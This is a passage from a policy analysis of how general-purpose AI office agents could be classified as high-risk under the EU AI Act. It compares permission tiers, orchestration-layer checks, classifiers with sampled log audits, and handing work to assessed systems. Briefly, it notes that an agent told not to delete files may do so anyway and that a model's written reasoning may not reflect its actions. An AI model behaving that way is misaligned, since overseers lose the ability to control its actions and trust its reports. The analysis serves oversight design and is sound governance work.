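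The chip cases are also an extreme test of declarations. The smugglers allegedly stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars and risked up to 20 years in prison. An HR manager who saves ten hours on a vacancy has no comparable reason to forge anything. Declarations about office agents will more often become false because staff find new uses for the agent after someone has signed a true statement, and harsher penalties for lying would do little to prevent that.

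## How could the decision be divided among several parties?

The people who know most about an agent's task usually gain from calling it harmless, and an authority with no stake in the answer rarely sees the task. Dividing the decision could help, because one party can set limits, another can check that the agent stays within them as it works, and a third can read the records afterwards. There are at least five ways to divide it. A good arrangement would have the decision made before any harm occurs, by someone who has the necessary information and gains nothing from a wrong answer. It would also cost a small firm little and let a rejected applicant find out who decided.

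### High-risk unless the vendor enforces its exclusions

Lawmakers could treat every general-purpose agent as high-risk until its vendor has technically prevented the listed uses. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines starts from a similar default but lets a vendor avoid it through consistent wording. *AI Agents Under EU Law* goes further, advising vendors who can't predict their customers' uses to restrict those uses both by contract and technically, or to design for the strictest category they can foresee. Making this advice a rule would probably require amending the Act.

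The rule would have to define what counts as enforcement. In its discussion of cybersecurity, *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that telling a model not to delete files isn't a security control, because the model may delete them anyway. The vendor should instead give the agent a connection that has no delete command. But ranking job applicants has no separate command to remove, because the agent does it by reading files and writing text, just as it does when working on contracts. The vendor can leave out connections to recruitment software, but a classifier has to catch the remaining cases. No classifier would catch them all, so the law would need to specify how many misses are acceptable.

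If the block failed in ordinary use, the vendor would be responsible for the error. A customer that deliberately bypassed it would become the provider under Article 25.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that a general purpose alone cannot make a system high-risk. If it could, Article 25(1)(c) would be pointless, since customers would have no general-purpose systems left to turn into high-risk ones. This is a strong argument against an automatic rule. It is weaker against a default high-risk classification that vendors can escape, because Article 25(1)(c) would still apply to customers who got around an enforced exclusion of high-risk uses.

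### Classifying by permissions and possible actions

A company could also set the category before anyone gives the agent a task, based on what the agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that a provider should begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it affects. The paper applies this to nine kinds of agent, including these four.

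| Kind of agent | Typical actions | Rules they can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screening CVs, ranking candidates, drafting refusals | High-risk under Annex III |
| Finance | Checking invoices, triggering payments | Data protection law; high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| IT operations | Restarting services, installing patches | Cybersecurity law; high-risk in critical infrastructure |
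| Personal assistant | Drafting emails, booking travel | Transparency duties, data protection law |

The 400-person company's office agent can do most of this, so classifying it by what it could do would put it in several rows.

The paper also suggests using the inventory while the agent is working. The inventory would have four levels: the domain, the business process, the type of decision and the individual action. Each action would inherit the risk labels of the levels above it. For the agent that sorted 120 applications, the levels might be employment, recruitment, shortlisting, and writing "reject" beside a name. Software would combine the inherited labels with live information, such as the model's confidence, to decide how closely a person must supervise the action. But something first has to recognise that writing "reject" is part of shortlisting, the same problem runtime classifiers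 face.

Classifying by permissions alone avoids this problem, but it classifies many harmless uses of powerful tools as high-risk. In the assumed workload of 100,000 tasks a day, 10,000 involve access to an HR system and only 500 of those are high-risk. A rule that treated access as high-risk would misclassify 95% of the 10,000. However, an auditor can check permissions but not intentions, and a company can reduce the false alarms by dividing permissions more finely. For example, an agent that can open the leave calendar but not the job applications could handle holiday requests without falling under the rule.

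The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this kind of division, with separate agents for the IT helpdesk and HR self-service. Singapore launched the framework in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

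Under the framework, an agent's risk depends partly on the domain, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

In one of the framework's case studies, the business automation software company Dayos applied such criteria to internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how serious an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

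| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, without an engineer |
| 30% | Failed connections, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

People set these tiers in advance, but the agent still reads each request and works out how urgent and complex it is. The tiers can be hard to tell apart. "Access requests" are in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting someone access often means changing a permission. IMDA reports that Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no figure for requests that ended up in the wrong tier.

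Spain's data protection authority adopted a simpler test in February 2026. Under its "rule of 2", which *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes, an agent needs human oversight if it processes untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and takes autonomous action affecting individuals. An agent that works through the recruitment mailbox and sends the refusals itself arguably does all three, so someone would have to oversee it even if nobody had classified the task as recruitment. But the rule comes from work on preventing data theft through planted instructions, and it doesn't assign legal categories. An agent that only saves a ranked list for the manager might not require oversight under the rule and still be doing high-risk work.

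When a company classifies tasks by permissions, it is responsible for the permissions it grants, and its administrator's records should show who granted them. The vendor is responsible if a tool can do more than its documentation states.

### A check at the layer that coordinates agents

Complex products often use several specialised agents and an orchestration layer that coordinates them. This layer, which is often a language model itself, breaks a request into smaller tasks, assigns each to an agent, passes information between agents and can pause for human approval.

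Hacker and Holweg call for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", but none of their six specific proposals puts a classification check there. The three that concern the AI Act would set minimum intervals for human review of high-risk agents, clarify that a customer can become a provider by repurposing an agent for a use covered by product-safety law, and give such customers a right to information from the model's maker. The other three concern contracts. One, an "authority traffic light", would show what an agent may agree to, using colours for people and digital certificates for machines. For example, an airline's chatbot could signal that it can sell tickets but can't grant discounts.

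A vendor could adapt those certificates to risk categories. Each specialised agent would carry a certificate listing the work it may do, and the orchestration layer could not assign it anything else. The orchestration layer is also a good place to apply the draft guidelines' rule on linked actions, because it has the whole plan before any agent starts, even if it splits "clear the recruitment mailbox" into steps that each look minor.

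The main weakness is that this layer can mistake the request for routine administration, just as a single agent can. A vendor can reduce this risk by having separate software inspect the plan. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD is adding related software that enforces company policies at the gateway its AI systems use, and it will not allow the highest levels of autonomy until that software is ready.

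Checking the whole plan doesn't require stopping all the work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the disputed one, so the agents could keep answering applicants' questions about parking while the ranking waited for approval.

Whoever runs the orchestration layer would be responsible for a missed task, but this becomes complicated when agents from several vendors work together. MSD avoids some of this difficulty by limiting vendors' agents to the vendors' own products by default. A small firm would probably have to rely on its vendor's orchestration layer, and the vendor has a reason to keep interruptions rare. The check also adds little if a single agent does the whole job, because there are no assignments to inspect.

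### A declaration, an independent classifier and sampled logs

In this arrangement, the company declares what it will use the agent for, a classifier from another supplier compares each task with the declaration, and an auditor reads a sample of the logs to look for tasks that the classifier missed. The declaration gives the classifier explicit limits, which greatly improved classifiers' performance in tests on coding agents.

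According to IMDA, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a strict version of the first two steps for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the HR director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks and records anything outside those terms. The hardware can enforce this declaration because payroll limits are mostly numbers and lists. A rule such as "Do not select candidates" is much harder to put in that form.

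The audit needs a well-chosen sample because missed tasks are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 450 of 500 high-risk tasks and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others. The auditor then has to look for the 50 missed tasks among all those the classifier did not flag.

| Where the auditor samples | Unflagged tasks | Chance that 200 logs include a missed task | Logs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
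| All tasks | About 99,400 | 10% | About 6,000 |
| Only tasks with access to an HR system | About 9,500 | 65% | About 570 |

At two minutes a log, the larger sample would take about 200 hours to read and the smaller one about 19. The second row assumes that all the high-risk tasks involve an HR system. The auditor should therefore concentrate on tasks that involve one, but also read a few other logs to catch high-risk tasks such as the drug-dose questions. A single small company might not need to sample. If its agent did 400 tasks a month with HR access, someone could read all of those logs in about 13 hours.

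The closest published example of a sampled audit is at Dayos, where a designated reviewer checks a cross-section of the lowest-risk requests biweekly, using a record of the agent's reasoning, classification and confidence. That record is useful, but the auditor in this arrangement should start from the agent's actions, because IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

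The audit needs logs, which the Act requires only for high-risk systems. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), an analysis of one platform that hosts agents, proposes giving every hosted agent a tamper-proof action log and a way to refer matters to a person. Hacker and Holweg object to logging every step because of the storage and energy required. A vendor could keep full logs only for flagged tasks and a random sample, with a short record of the rest. But if an applicant later complained about a task without a full log, the short record might not show what the agent did.

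Dividing the work among three parties also makes it easier for each to blame the others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a warning that the person overseeing a system can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. The best answer is to assign responsibility in advance. The company would answer for a false or outdated declaration, and the vendor for any other task the classifier missed. The vendor could then recover its losses from the classifier's supplier if the software performed worse than promised. These rules would settle who pays without changing who counts as the provider.

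The classifier's supplier still has a reason to keep interruptions rare, and an auditor the vendor chooses and pays may be lenient too. A market surveillance authority could reduce both problems by selecting some of the logs itself and publishing the error rates.

### Passing the task to a separately assessed system

The general agent could also stop when it reaches a high-risk task and pass the work to a product that has already gone through the high-risk procedure. If an HR manager asked the office agent to sort 120 applications, it would send them unopened to a recruitment system whose provider has tested how accurately and fairly it ranks people. Once the manager had decided whom to interview, the office agent could book the interviews.

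The agent has to pass the applications to the recruitment system before removing any. If it first removed those that looked weak, it would already have made a selection that the recruitment system's test results wouldn't cover. Under the draft guidelines, an authority might also assess the agent and the recruitment system together.

This arrangement limits how many products need a full assessment. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that how a provider defines its system's scope affects how many conformity assessments it needs. The recruitment system would need one, while the office agent would need none as long as its own purpose included no listed use.

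Somebody still has to recognise a high-risk task before passing it to a specialised system. But false alarms are less of a burden than when a person has to review each one, because the specialised system could return a wrongly flagged holiday request within seconds. The vendor could therefore set its classifier to flag more tasks and miss fewer high-risk ones.

The office agent's vendor would be responsible for failing to hand over a task, and the recruitment system's provider for a poor ranking. A company that sold both products would have a reason to hand over too many tasks, because each transfer could bring in a fee, while one that sold only the office agent might prefer to keep the work.

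Suitable specialised products exist, such as X0PA's recruitment agents, which score candidates and explain the ranking but keep recruiters in charge of shortlisting and final selection, according to IMDA. IMDA's case study doesn't describe an assessment under the AI Act or a general agent passing work to X0PA. A company that fills 20 vacancies a year would do better to sort applications by hand unless a licence for such a product cost less than the roughly €8,000 of recruiters' time that the agent saves.

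### The four tasks under each arrangement

All five arrangements would let the agent summarise the contract, although a vendor that enforced no exclusions would have to meet the high-risk duties for the whole product. They differ more on the other three tasks.

| Arrangement | 120 job applications | Drug-dose question | Server check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk by default | The vendor blocks the task or has its agent assessed | No effect unless the vendor also blocks medical advice | No effect |
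| Permissions | Stricter treatment before the agent opens a file | Missed, because it needs no special access | Stricter treatment, though the Act doesn't list the task |
| Check on coordination | The plan reveals the comparison of candidates | Probably missed, because one agent answers at once | Depends on whether the rules cover network tools |
| Declaration, classifier and audit | Outside the declaration, so the classifier should flag it | Outside the declaration, so the classifier should flag it | Allowed as IT support |
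| Separate system | A recruitment system ranks the applicants | A certified dosing tool or a nurse answers | A security tool checks only the company's own addresses |

Passing tasks on gives the most useful answers, because the employee still gets the work done. Only the combination of declaration, classifier and audit might catch a missed dose question later. That combination could also wrongly allow the server check if the employee mistyped the address, because testing a stranger's machine still looks like IT support.

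The mailbox request is harder under all five. A permission rule works if the company has restricted the recruitment mailbox, and a check on coordination works if the plan mentions comparing people. Otherwise the decision depends on a classifier or on the agent noticing that its task has changed.

### Which arrangements have companies tried?

Only permission tiers seem to be in regular use. The check on coordination is partly built at MSD. Declarations, classifiers and log reviews exist separately, but no company seems to have published results from combining them with an independent auditor. No documented case seems to exist of a general agent handing high-risk work to a system assessed under the AI Act, which is unsurprising because the duties do not apply yet. A legal default that depends on technical enforcement has not been put into practice. The examples in Singapore's framework are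 companies' own case studies and lack the error rates needed to compare them.

Standards bodies have mostly worked on permissions and logging. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which used working drafts from January 2026, the planned European cybersecurity standard for AI covers limits on what a system may access and do. Its example is an email agent that can read messages but not send or delete them. Other drafts cover logging, human oversight and the agent's level of autonomy. These standards explain how to meet the high-risk requirements, so they apply after someone has classified the system. As the paper describes them, none sets out a way to classify individual tasks.

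An international draft on human oversight assumes that a system presents separate results to a reviewer, an assumption that doesn't fit a group of agents passing work among themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Its request for information covered agents' identities and controls on their behaviour.

### Comparing the arrangements

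| Arrangement | Is it early enough? | What does the decider know? | Who gains from too low a category? | Cost to a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk by default | Yes | The product, but no actual tasks | The vendor, though an inspector can test the block | High for a vendor, low for a customer |
| Permissions | Yes | What the agent could do | The company, which wants fewer delays | Low |
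| Check on coordination | Usually | The plan | The vendor, if it runs the layer | High, unless the vendor provides it |
| Declaration, classifier and audit | Yes for the classifier, no for the audit | The declared uses, the task and later the log | The company and both suppliers, unless the auditor is independent | Moderate, and it recurs every month |
| Separate system | Yes, if something recognises the task | As much as the classifier or agent that triggers the transfer | The vendor, unless it earns a fee from transfers | A licence fee |

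A rejected applicant wouldn't learn who made the classification from any of these arrangements alone. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Applicants ranked by a separate recruitment system therefore have the best chance of finding out, because they would know that a high-risk system was involved and could look for it in the EU database. If an office agent that falls outside the high-risk category does the ranking, the duty doesn't apply.

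The Act's general transparency rules may not help either. Hacker and Holweg think that an agent that only sends someone an email need not disclose that it is AI, because the recipient isn't interacting with it directly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* would extend the duty to people who receive an agent's messages. Hacker and Holweg's reading better fits the wording of Article 50, which covers systems intended to interact directly with people. But even on the broader reading, an applicant would learn only that AI had written the refusal, not how anyone had classified the ranking.

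The arrangements work better together. Permissions are an easy way to set a starting category, and the agent's own label could raise that category but not lower it. A classifier could then send likely high-risk tasks to an assessed system, and an auditor could check a sample of logs from the remaining tasks. A small company could buy most of this from its vendor, but someone outside the vendor should choose which logs are checked.

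The vendor should also keep a short record of each task's category, who or what set it, and when. If lawmakers gave applicants a right to see that record, someone whose application went into the "reject" pile could learn that the company had classified the task as "email administration" and whom to ask about it.
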